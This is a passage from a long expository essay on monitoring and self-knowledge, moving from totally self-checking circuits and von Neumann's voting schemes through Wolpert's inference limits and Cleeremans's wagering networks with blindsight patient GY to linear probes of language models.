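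Smith and Metze (1975), in *General Design Rules for the Construction of m-out-of-n Totally Self-Checking Checkers*, give exact definitions that follow those in Douglas Anderson's doctoral thesis. Each is relative to a list of possible faults, such as wires stuck at 0 or 1. A circuit is *self-testing* if every fault on the list makes it produce an invalid output for at least one valid input. It is *fault-secure* if, given valid inputs, no fault on the list makes it produce a wrong output that looks valid. A *totally self-checking* circuit has both properties. A totally self-checking checker must also, when working properly, produce an invalid output for every invalid input. Anderson and Metze (1973), in *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes*, mention the practical benefit that nobody has to test the checker periodically to find out whether it can still detect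 errors.

A checker with one output can't meet these requirements if a fixed value, say 1, means that the message is valid, because the output wire might get stuck at 1 and no valid message would reveal the fault. Carter and Schneider therefore used two outputs. The patterns 01 and 10 mean no error, and 00 and 11 mean an error in either the message or the checker. To check a nine-bit message, they split it into groups of five and four bits, and a separate circuit for each group outputs 1 if the group has an odd number of 1s. In a valid message exactly one group has an odd number of 1s, so the two outputs differ. Four well-chosen messages are enough to test every gate.

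The *two-rail checker* is small enough to work through completely. Each signal travels on two wires that should carry opposite values. For instance, two detectors might watch the same pixel, with x₀ as the output of one and x₁ as the inverted output of the other, so that x₀ and x₁ are opposite when the detectors agree. Two more detectors watch another pixel and supply y₀ and y₁. The checker's outputs are

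f = x₀y₀ + x₁y₁

g = x₀y₁ + x₁y₀

where a product means "and" and a plus sign means "or". When both pairs are valid, f is 1 if x₀ and y₀ are the same, and g is 1 if they differ. Exactly one of these must be so.

| (x₀, x₁) | (y₀, y₁) | (f, g) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Valid |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Valid |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Valid |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Valid |
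| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Error |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Error |

If the first pair is (0, 0), every product contains a 0, so f and g are both 0. If it is (1, 1), then f = y₀ + y₁ and g = y₁ + y₀, which are always equal. The formulas are symmetric in the two pairs, so an invalid second pair also gives equal outputs.

The checker has four "and" gates, one for each product, and two "or" gates. If the gate for x₀y₀ is stuck at 0, the fault shows up when both pairs are (1, 0), because the output is then (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). If the gate is stuck at 1, f is always 1, and the output is (1, 1) whenever it should have been (0, 1). No gate feeds both f and g, so one broken gate can't turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). A broken input wire makes its pair equal at some point, and the checker then reports an error because the pair is invalid.

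Since the outputs are another two-rail pair, they can be an input to another checker. Four checkers reduce eight pairs to four, two more reduce these to two, and a seventh reduces them to one. An error anywhere in this tree produces an equal pair, which leads to equal pairs through to the final output.

### What still has to be trusted

A circuit still has to detect when the last two wires have the same value, because another two-rail checker would only produce two more wires. Carter and Schneider used a separate sensing device for this and required it to tolerate a single failure. They suggested, among other options, building it in triplicate and taking a vote. Engineers still have to trust this one part, but it is small enough that they can build it carefully.

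They also have to trust the list of faults. Smith and Metze admit that wires stuck at 0 or 1 don't represent every way that hardware fails. They also assume that if some wires get stuck at the same value, the checker will reveal this before another wire gets stuck at the opposite value. If f is stuck at 1 and g at 0, a two-rail checker reports (1, 0) forever, but it will usually reveal the first fault before the second occurs. If f gets stuck at 1 first, and half of all inputs should make it 0, the chance that twenty independent inputs in a row fail to expose the fault is about one in a million.

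This calculation needs inputs that vary. If the second pair is always (0, 1), the gates for x₀y₀ and x₁y₀ never have to output a 1, so nobody will notice if they are stuck at 0. Designers have tried to reduce the variety that a checker needs, and *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker*, by Omaña, Rossi and Metra, describes one that needs only two different valid inputs. According to *Totally Self-Checking CMOS Circuits Using a Hybrid Realization*, the self-testing property is also difficult to achieve in CMOS, the usual technology for chips, especially when input signals don't all change at the same moment.

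The code also limits which errors a checker can detect. A parity checker misses two changed bits because the second change restores the message's parity. In memories, several bits often all fail to the same value. Engineers can detect these faults with an *m-out-of-n code*, in which exactly m of the n bits in a valid message are 1. However many 1s turn into 0s, the total will then be wrong. But no code detects a valid message that is false. If both detectors respond to a red plastic bag as they would to a ripe tomato, they agree, and the two-rail checker indicates no error.

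### Taking a vote

A self-checking circuit reveals a fault but doesn't correct it. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give the right answer even though its parts sometimes fail. He assumed that each part fails with probability ε, independently of the others. If the answer comes out on a single wire, the machine can't be more reliable than the last part the answer passes through.

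Without correction, the result is much worse. One of his examples is a memory that keeps a bit by passing it round a loop. If each pass has a 1% chance of reversing the bit, after 100 passes the memory is right only about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A chain of imperfect monitors loses information in the same way.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and feed their answers into a *majority organ*, whose output is whatever at least two of its three inputs are. If each copy is wrong with probability η, then two or more are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ may also fail, so the final answer is wrong with probability

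η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With copies that are wrong 10% of the time and an organ that fails 1% of the time, the answer is wrong about 3.7% of the time. If we build this arrangement three times and vote again, the error rate falls to 1.4%, and another round brings it to just under 1.1%. Further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1% because the last organ fails that often.

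Voting helps only if the organs that take the vote fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, the error rate of any answer approaches 50% as the machine keeps voting. For example, if the organs fail 20% of the time and the copies start out wrong 10% of the time, the answer is wrong 22% of the time after one vote and 27% after two.

These figures are for a machine that only needs to protect an answer it already has. For networks that compute something, von Neumann could prove that his construction worked only if the organs fail less than 0.73% of the time, and a final error rate of 2% required organs that fail at most 0.41% of the time. He said the 0.73% limit had no absolute significance, since more voting at each step would relax it. The construction also roughly triples the number of organs for every extra step, so ten steps would take about 59,000 organs, and he called the procedure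 impractical.

Von Neumann got around the limit set by the last organ by replacing each wire with a large bundle, so that the answer never has to pass through a single part. If nearly all the wires in a bundle are on, it stands for 1, and if nearly all are off, it stands for 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With good enough parts and enough wires, malfunctions can be made as rare as anyone likes. For example, a bundle of 100 wires could drive 100 small motors on the same arm, and the arm would still move correctly if three motors turned the wrong way.

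The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect to find in real brains. Later work kept the idea of many parts working in parallel. Gács (1986) states that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, since information stored anywhere decays unless something actively maintains it.

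The assumption of independence matters more than any of the thresholds. Von Neumann thought it more realistic to assume that failures depend on one another. If a shadow falls on the tomato, three identical detectors will probably all misread it in the same way, so their unanimous vote will be no more accurate than one detector.

### Questions that a device can't answer

Some limits apply even to devices that never break. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert considered what a device could be guaranteed to get right about the universe that contains it, regardless of the laws of physics or the device's computing power.

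Let U be a set of possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The question function X(u) gives the question that the device faces in history u, and the answer function Y(u) gives its answer, yes or no, each of which occurs in some history. Let Γ(u) be any property that varies between histories, such as whether it is cloudy in London at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if and only if

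for every value γ of Γ, there is a question x such that, in every history where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

This covers predictions, where the answer comes before noon, as well as observations and memories, where it comes afterwards. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories and uses numbers, but it works equally well with the weather:

| History | Question | Answer | Weather at noon |
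|---|---|---|---|
| a | Is it clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Is it cloudy? | No | Clear |
| c | Is it clear? | No | Cloudy |

The device weakly infers the weather because it answers each question correctly in every history where it is asked that question. It always reports that the weather isn't cloudy, which is correct whenever someone asks because nobody asks on a cloudy day.

No device can infer every property of the universe, because one of those properties is the device's own answer. To infer that property, the device would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer no?" This would require it to answer yes if its answer is no, and no if its answer is yes, which is impossible.

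The property can be as ordinary as whether a lamp is lit at noon. Suppose the lamp lights up at noon if and only if the device said no at eleven, and the device is asked at ten whether the lamp will be lit. If it says yes, the lamp stays dark, and if it says no, the lamp lights up. Typing the correct answer into the device beforehand wouldn't help, because it would still have to say yes or no, and either answer would be wrong. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could work out the whole future from the present state of the universe. Wolpert concluded that even a deterministic universe couldn't contain such an intellect if it had to give its predictions before the events.

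A second device could predict the lamp, but no team of devices could cover every property, even with an overseer that chooses the right device for each question. The team and its overseer together also make up a device, and that combined device could not predict a lamp wired to the overseer's answer.

This is less clearly a limit on knowledge. The device's state carries perfect information about its own answer, and the device could show a correct forecast of the lamp on a second screen after answering. It can't give the correct forecast in the one place that controls the lamp. Similarly, nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will you say no?", but someone who has decided to say "no" may know what they are going to say.

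### Alice and Bob

No device can infer its own answer. Wolpert proved that two devices also can't infer each other's answers if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that any question to one can occur together with any question to the other.

The two devices are Alice and Bob. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, there is a question that makes her answer yes exactly when Bob answers no. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, there is a question that makes him answer yes exactly when Alice answers yes. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a history in which they receive these two questions together.

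| Alice: "Is Bob saying no?" | Bob: "Is Alice saying yes?" | Who is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alice |
| Yes | No | Bob |
| No | Yes | Bob |
| No | No | Alice |

Alice is right only if the answers differ, and Bob is right only if they match, so one of them is wrong in every case and they can't both infer the other's answer. (In his summary of the proof, Flint counts both as wrong in the last two cases, but one error is enough.) Allowing occasional mistakes doesn't help much. On these two questions, their error rates must add up to 100%, so if Alice is right 90% of the time, Bob is right 10% of the time.

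One device can still infer the other. In a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. The proof fails if the devices aren't distinguishable, for instance because the two awkward questions are never asked together.

The theorem also doesn't prevent two computers from checking each other for faults. Each can send a signal every second and raise an alarm if the other stops sending. Each computer's alarm then depends on a signal the other has already sent, so neither has to be right about an answer that depends on its own.

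### The camera that infers sleepiness

Wolpert wanted a theory under which a rock on the moon doesn't know whether it is in sunlight, because a rock can't answer questions. But weak inference doesn't restrict what counts as a question or an answer. Wolpert calls the definition very unrestrictive and says that a device gets credit even when it is right by accident.

Flint gives an extreme example, a camera that records video in his house. He stipulates that his sleepiness has a level from 0 to 255, and that the brightness of the top-left pixel at noon is the camera's "question". If the brightness is 90, the question is whether his sleepiness is exactly 90. He imagines a perfect method, Z, for working out his sleepiness from an image. He defines the camera's "answer" as yes if the pixel's brightness equals the level that Z gives for the image, and no otherwise. Every level of sleepiness now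 has a question that the camera always answers correctly, so the camera weakly infers how sleepy he is.

The camera has only recorded an image. The understanding of sleepy faces is in Z, which belongs to whoever defined the answer function, much as Putnam had to know the state of the wheel before he could find it in a rock. The same method works for the rock on the moon. Let the question be "Is it sunny?" if a certain grain of dust lies on the rock's left side and "Is it dark?" if it lies on the right. Let the answer be yes if the grain is on the left and the rock is warm, or if the grain is on the right and the rock is cold, and no otherwise. If the rock is warm only in sunlight, the answers to both questions are correct.

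For what he calls physical knowledge, Wolpert also requires that each question get a yes in some histories and a no in others. That excludes the device that always denies that it is cloudy, but the camera and the rock can both satisfy it. Flint suggested measuring how complicated a circuit is needed to read the answers off the physical system. A robot that prints "yes" needs a simple circuit, whereas the camera needs one that can interpret faces. This seems a good way to tell how much of the work of finding the answers is left to the circuit, though it gives only a degree, not a line between knowing and not knowing.

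The objection doesn't affect the impossibility proofs, because two devices that can't infer each other by a generous standard can't do so by a stricter one. But Flint wanted to find out whether a particular machine was modelling a particular thing, and a standard that a camera meets by accident doesn't help much with that.

### Reliability and knowledge

Asking what guarantees that a checker works leads to a regress, and no circuit can end it with certainty, just as no number of messengers could make the two generals certain. Engineers stop adding checks when the chance of error is small enough. Each extra copy or test can reduce that chance even though it is built from the same imperfect parts, so a check can help even if no later check is perfect.

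The monitoring regress comes instead from the premise that a monitor must know what state the detector is in. For catching errors, the two-rail checker is a counterexample, because its six gates do the monitor's job without having to know anything. So anyone who wanted a monitor only because a detector might fail unnoticed has no reason to ask for another monitor. Wolpert's theorems don't bring the regress back, because they rule out only devices that get everything right, and knowing whether a pixel is red doesn't require that.

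Self-checking and voting help to provide the reliability that reliabilists say knowledge requires, although if a detector has no beliefs, adding six gates won't give it any. Philosophers who agree with Lehrer about Mr Truetemp will be less impressed. His surgeon could replace the implant with a totally self-checking one that stops producing thoughts about the temperature as soon as it detects a fault. Truetemp would be even less likely to be wrong, but he would still have no idea why the thoughts came to him or whether to trust them. If the surgeon told him about the new implant, he would have a reason to trust them, but he would have had much the same reason if the surgeon had told him that the old one had never been wrong.

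## A network that bets on another network's answers

An engineer wrote the rules for all the monitors considered so far. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues in Brussels instead built an artificial neural network that had to learn to bet on whether a second network's answers were right, using information it received from that network. They hoped to show how knowledge that only guides a system's behavior could become available to the system itself.

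### In the system or for the system

The distinction comes from "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), by the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. Knowledge is *in* a system if it guides the system's performance of some task. It is knowledge *for* the system only if other processes can also use it for something else.

Karmiloff-Smith had found evidence for this in children's drawings. She asked children to draw a man, and then a man who doesn't exist. The youngest, aged about four to six, could draw an ordinary man easily, but their impossible men mostly had a part missing or the wrong size. Children of eight to ten also added extra heads or parts of animals. On her account, the younger children have a procedure they can only run from start to finish, while the older ones have *redescribed* it in a form that gives them access to its parts. The first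 redescriptions needn't be conscious, and the child can put them into words only later.

Redescription can make performance worse for a while. Four-year-olds can balance a block on a narrow bar by feel, even if one end is secretly weighted. Many six-year-olds place every block at its midpoint and then say the weighted ones are impossible to balance. They have an idea about balancing that they could apply elsewhere, but they are worse at the task than the four-year-olds. By about eight, children can balance both kinds of block.

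*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes an experiment that suggests the same kind of gap. Ted Ruffman and colleagues asked three-year-olds to predict where characters in a story would go, and to bet on their predictions with counters they could exchange for stickers. The children tended to bet heavily on wrong predictions while looking at the right place.

In *Learning & Labeling* (1993), Dennett agreed that psychology needed a model of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented." Carassa and Tirassa objected that Karmiloff-Smith's theory is about how people use knowledge, not how they represent it. If they are right, copying information into a new format makes no difference until something uses the copy.

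### A network that learned nationality

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new one, and training adjusts the connections to reduce the network's errors. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called *hidden units*. James McClelland built a network that learned about balance scales. He recalls in Thomas, Mareschal and Knowland's *Taking Development Seriously* that Karmiloff-Smith thought such models left out redescription, the part that mattered more to her.

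In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) use a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986 to explain what is missing. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Maria" and "wife", the network had to produce the right name, "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were both Italian. After training, some hidden units nevertheless responded to nationality or age, because these helped predict who was related to whom.

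Cleeremans and his colleagues considered it obvious that Hinton's network knows nothing about nationality, and added that it doesn't know it has these representations either. The second claim is easier to accept, since the hidden units only help to produce a name. But it doesn't support the first claim unless knowing something requires knowing that one knows it. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) put the point better in *Know thyself*, where they say that a trained network has knowledge but doesn't, in any sense, know that it has it.

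They connected this with consciousness through the *radical plasticity thesis*, which holds that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. Cleeremans (2011) describes the conscious mind as the brain's implicit theory about itself. The thesis is related to Rosenthal's theory and faces a similar objection, that it isn't clear why adding a second representation would make an unconscious one conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues answered that the second representation gives the system information about its own states. They also required that the system learn this for itself and care about what happens to it, which they thought no artificial system of the time could do. Their networks were therefore meant to show how a system might learn to evaluate its own answers, not to be conscious.

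### Ten digits and two bets

In Cleeremans and colleagues' first simulation, a network with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units learned to recognise the ten digits. A second network received the values of the 5 hidden units and learned to reproduce the values of all 35 units in the first. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network's error had fallen further from its starting level than the first network's had. The researchers took this to mean that the second network was extracting information that wasn't available to the first. That seems too strong, because there were only ten digits, so the second network only had to match ten patterns of hidden units with ten states of the whole network.

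In the second simulation, the digits were made of seven segments, as on a digital watch. The first network had 100 hidden units, which fed into another 100 in the second network. These led to two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. The second network was trained to bet high when the first was right and low when it was wrong. In a "low awareness" version, used for comparison, the second network learned at a millionth of the normal rate.

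At first, the bets were good because the first network was usually wrong and the second usually bet low. They got worse until about the 40th pass, when the first network was right half the time and the bets were no better than chance. They then improved as the second network began to bet high. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that at its "most doubtful moment" the second network was exploring the hidden units for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

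However, a network that ignored the hidden units would produce a curve of the same shape. If the first network is right with probability p, always betting low gives a good bet with probability 1 − p, and always betting high gives one with probability p. The better of these two policies succeeds 90% of the time when p is 0.1, 50% when p is 0.5, and 90% again when p is 0.9. We therefore can't tell from the overall share of good bets whether the second network learned anything from the first one's states. To find out, we need to compare its bets after right and wrong answers at the same stage of training.

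### GY's bets

The simulations imitate experiments on people, the best known of whom is a man called GY. A car accident when he was eight damaged the visual cortex on the left side of his brain and left him blind in most of the right half of his visual field. He has blindsight, so he can often say whether something is in the blind area, or where it is, while insisting that he is guessing.

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey published a study in which GY said whether a faint striped pattern had appeared and then bet on his answer. According to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*, he bet either £1 or 50p, which he won if he was right and lost if he was wrong. He was right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. Persaud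 and his colleagues concluded that he wasn't aware that he was right. They preferred bets to questions because money gives people a reason to reveal what they think, and because nobody has to interpret a word like "aware".

In another task, GY had to say where a stimulus was. When it was faint, he was right 74% of the time but bet high only 18% of the time. At the same stakes, 100 such trials would have earned him £27, whereas betting high every time would have earned £48. When it was clearer, he was right 90% of the time and bet high on 74% of trials.

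Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher proposed a different explanation, that people bet low because they dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Suppose someone weighs a loss λ times as heavily as an equal gain and is right with probability p. Adding £1 to the stake is then worth

p − λ(1 − p)

to them, which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Someone who weighs losses and gains equally should bet high whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong. If losses count double, they need to be at least 67% sure.

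Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested this explanation on 13 people, who decided whether briefly flashed letters formed a word and then bet on their answers. The low bet was always 50p, but the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10 in different parts of the experiment. As the high bet got larger, participants used it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognising words. On average, they weighed losses about 2.74 times as heavily as gains. By the simple calculation above, someone like that should bet high only if they are at least 73% sure, so a person who knew they were right 70% of the time might bet low every time. Fleming and Dolan also infer that a different high stake could have made GY's 48% look like more awareness or less.

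Persaud replies that experimenters can allow for attitudes to money by comparing the same person's bets under different conditions. GY did bet high when the stimuli were clear, but he was also right more often then. A loss-averse person could sensibly accept a bet with a 90% chance of being right and refuse the same bet at 74%.

Which answers GY bet high on is better evidence than how often he bet high. Loss aversion explains why someone makes few high bets, but a loss-averse person who can tell when he is right will still place those bets mostly on correct answers. With faint stimuli, GY was correct on 67% of the trials where he bet high and 76% of those where he bet low. His bets don't seem to have tracked his accuracy at all, though he made too few high bets for the difference between these figures to mean much.

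This also bears on an argument by Colin Clifford and colleagues, who showed that a model could mimic GY's behaviour in the first task even if he based his answers and his bets on the same sensory evidence. Persaud replied that GY would then have used the evidence well when answering but poorly when betting, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware of it. But someone might also bet this way because he demands stronger evidence before risking more money. If that were all GY was doing, though, we would expect his answers in the second task to have been more accurate when he bet high than when he bet low.

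*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared betting on an answer with stating one's confidence in it. Seventy students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, and then judged whether new strings followed them too. One group bet one or two sweets on each answer, while the other said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups judged about two-thirds of the strings correctly. The bettors staked only one sweet on 63% of trials, while the other group said they were guessing on 46%. Among the bettors, the more risk-averse appeared to have less conscious knowledge. Dienes and Seth found no such relation in the group who answered in words.

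They then let people choose between betting on their own answer and betting on a random process, so nobody had anything to lose. Even when people were just as willing to bet on the random process, their answers were right more often than chance. Loss aversion therefore distorts the original bets, but it doesn't explain all the evidence that people can have information without being aware of it.

### What the networks reproduced

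Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 pairs of networks to imitate GY. The first network in each pair learned to reproduce its input, a pattern showing where a stimulus was. Its most active output unit counted as its answer. The second network subtracted each output from the corresponding input and used the differences to choose a high or low bet. After training, the researchers added noise to the input patterns to imitate faint stimuli.

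They report that the results closely match GY's. Their measure is the share of good bets, meaning high ones after right answers and low ones after wrong answers, which was 48.5% with the noisy patterns and 66% with the clear ones. But this measure mixes the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general willingness to bet high. Fleming and Dolan separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

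sensitivity = z(h) − z(f)

Here h is the proportion of right answers that get a high bet and f is the proportion of wrong answers that do. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the bets are unrelated to accuracy, the sensitivity is 0. Applied to the percentages that Pasquali and colleagues give, the formula yields roughly these values:

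| | Right answers | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% | −0.25 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 0.99 |
| Networks, clear patterns | 80% | 63% | 22.5% | 1.09 |

GY's bets distinguish right answers from wrong ones when he can see, but not when he can't. The networks' bets distinguish them almost equally well in both conditions, and noise mainly makes the second network bet high less often. So the simulation is a better model of cautious betting than of blindsight.

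The networks may do so well with noisy patterns because the second network has, in effect, the correct answer, although noise distorts it. The first network's task is to copy its input, so subtracting its output from its input shows how wrong its answer is.

Another simulation concerned the letter strings from the experiment by Persaud and his colleagues. People in that experiment classified 81% of new strings correctly and bet high after 45% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so their bets were weakly related to their accuracy. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the statistical test Persaud's team used couldn't accommodate this kind of partial relation. After the experimenters explained the rules, people bet high after about 73% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones.

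For this task, Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second network on random patterns. They then fixed its connections, reset the first network and trained it on the letter strings. After short training, the first network was right 72% of the time and 56% of the bets were good. After long training, it was right 98% of the time, far more often than the people who knew the rules, yet the second network bet low on 36% of trials. The match with people is again loose, but the simulation shows that a network can learn to bet on one kind of material and apply the skill to another. This is closer to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wanted than anything in Hinton's network, because the betting skill isn't tied to one task.

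The third simulation used the Iowa gambling task, a card game in which players choose from four decks, two of which make money in the long run and two of which lose it. In the version with bets, people usually turned over at least 30 cards from the good decks before they began to bet heavily on them. The delay disappeared when the experimenters asked players every ten cards what they knew about the decks. The networks showed the same delay when the second network learned slowly, and almost none when it learned fast. Because Pasquali and colleagues set the learning rates themselves, this shows only that slow learning by a monitor is a possible cause of the delay in people.

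### Reading the states or checking the answers

In the card game, the second network needed access to the first one's hidden units, because nothing in the input indicated which card would win. In the other two simulations, it compared only inputs and outputs. In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues described a second network with access to the hidden units as independent of the causal chain in the first. In 2010, they argued instead that a monitor trained on the hidden units depends on the first network's task, so its knowledge stays in the system, whereas comparing inputs and outputs provides a separate judgement of accuracy.

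The three simulations can't show which version is better, because they also differ in the task and in how the second network learned. A fair test would train both kinds of monitor on the same first network for the same amount of time and compare their sensitivity to new errors.

After training, the input to a network like these determines the values of its hidden units, so the hidden units can't carry more information than the input does about whether the answer is right. But they may make that information much easier to use. Suppose a network gives "red" a score of 0.51 and "not red" 0.49. It gives the same answer as it would with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. A monitor that receives only the answer can't distinguish these cases, and one that also receives the input would have to repeat much of the first network's work. A monitor that reads the scores can bet low in the first case. The scores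 won't help, though, if the network confidently mistakes a red plastic bag for a ripe tomato.

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw gave a reason to want some independence in a 2017 paper on how people evaluate their decisions. If confidence came from exactly the evidence behind a choice, nobody could think a choice they had just made was probably wrong, because the same evidence would have led them to choose the other option. Yet people often realise as they press a button that it is the wrong one. In Fleming and Daw's model, confidence draws on separate but related evidence, as well as on the action itself. But if the separate evidence is about the world, the monitor is partly another sensor, like the one that could detect the garden sprinkler.

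### What a bet adds

A second network can add *calibrated* confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Two sizes of bet allow only a crude version of this. Later researchers have mostly asked people for finer ratings and compared these with their performance on the task. In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a measure called meta-d′, which is the sensitivity to the stimulus that an ideal observer would need to produce someone's confidence ratings. If a person's actual sensitivity is 2 and their meta-d′ is 1, their ratings use only half the sensitivity shown in their answers. Such measures are still imperfect. In 2025, Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 of them and found that many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and that most gave unstable results when the same people returned on another day.

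Confidence can also help control what a system does, but in these simulations nothing used the bets. Pasquali and colleagues assumed that a second network could influence the first, but didn't explore this. Their networks resemble the version of the tomato-picking program that records doubtful readings without acting on them. But with noisy patterns, the first network was right on about 94% of the trials where the second bet high, compared with 78.5% overall. An arm that moved only after a high bet would make far fewer mistakes, although it would move on only 31% of trials.

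In 2021, Mitsuo Kawato and Aurelio Cortese proposed a theory that gives the monitor this kind of control. They suggest that the brain contains many pairs of models. In each pair, one model infers causes from sensory signals and the other predicts the signals from the causes. A network in the prefrontal cortex monitors the pairs and gives more influence, and more opportunity to learn, to those that agree best and predict rewards best. In this theory, the monitor's output determines which pairs take part in perception and action, a function that the betting networks' monitors lacked. *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (Cortese and Kawato, 2024) relates the proposal to other theories of consciousness.

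GY seems to lack some of this control. *The nature of blindsight* describes a test in which he had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for instance "right" when an arrow pointed left. He could do the ordinary version of the task but performed at chance on the reversed one. He could apparently use the information for one response but not for its opposite, which makes this a clear human example of knowledge that is in a system but not available to it. How firmly he denies seeing anything may partly depend on the question, though. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports that he was biased towards saying "no" when asked whether a stimulus was present, but that the bias went away when he was invited to guess if he wasn't sure.

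It is much less clear that the second network adds knowledge. By the standard that Cleeremans and colleagues applied to Hinton's network, whatever the second network has learned about the first is only *in* the second network, since nothing else uses its bets. An output that no other part of a system uses isn't available to that system in any useful sense, so it wouldn't help them to reply that the two networks form one system. Connecting the bets to an arm or to the first network would make them available, and Carassa and Tirassa could fairly say that the connection had made the difference.

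The same question arises about GY. If the experimenters told him that he is right about 74% of the time, he could bet high on every trial and earn £48 instead of £27. He would then know something new about himself, as Mr Truetemp did after a month with a thermometer. But he would be no better at saying where the light was. He would also be no better at picking out the trials on which he was wrong, though a good monitor could help him do that. Whether he already knows where the light is when he answers correctly depends on whether someone can know a thing while believing he is only guessing. Radford thought Albert did when he gave the date of Queen Elizabeth's death.

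## A language model and the probe that reads it

A language model is an artificial neural network that has learned to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Like the second network in Cleeremans's simulations, a *probe* receives the internal states of a network and learns to judge something about them. But researchers apply a probe from outside, usually to find out what a model has information about. Flint wanted a definition of knowledge for much the same purpose.

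### How to train a probe

A language model processes a text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer takes as its input. To train a probe for nouns, researchers run labelled sentences through the model and save the activations h of each word at one layer. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for other words. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

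If the probe does well, the activations carry information about nouns. This is a weak conclusion, because the text carries that information too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The ability to identify nouns may then lie in the probe, just as the understanding of sleepy faces lay in the method Flint applied to his camera's images.

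Their *control tasks* measure how much a probe can do by itself. The real task was to give each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this, so a probe has to memorise the labels. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They got these results with ELMo, a language model from 2018:

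| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at identifying parts of speech, but it could memorise almost any labels. We can therefore infer less about ELMo from its success.

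Control tasks don't isolate the probe perfectly. A random label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also carry information about its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method partly for this reason, after a probe that seemed selective by other tests got 74% of the random labels right. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, so that a complicated probe scores worse than an equally accurate simple one, which is similar to Thompson's proposal about inscriptions on rocks. Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for judging a probe.

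### Editing an imaginary board

Even a very selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its output changes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million random games, without being given the rules or shown a board.

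The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that began with it.

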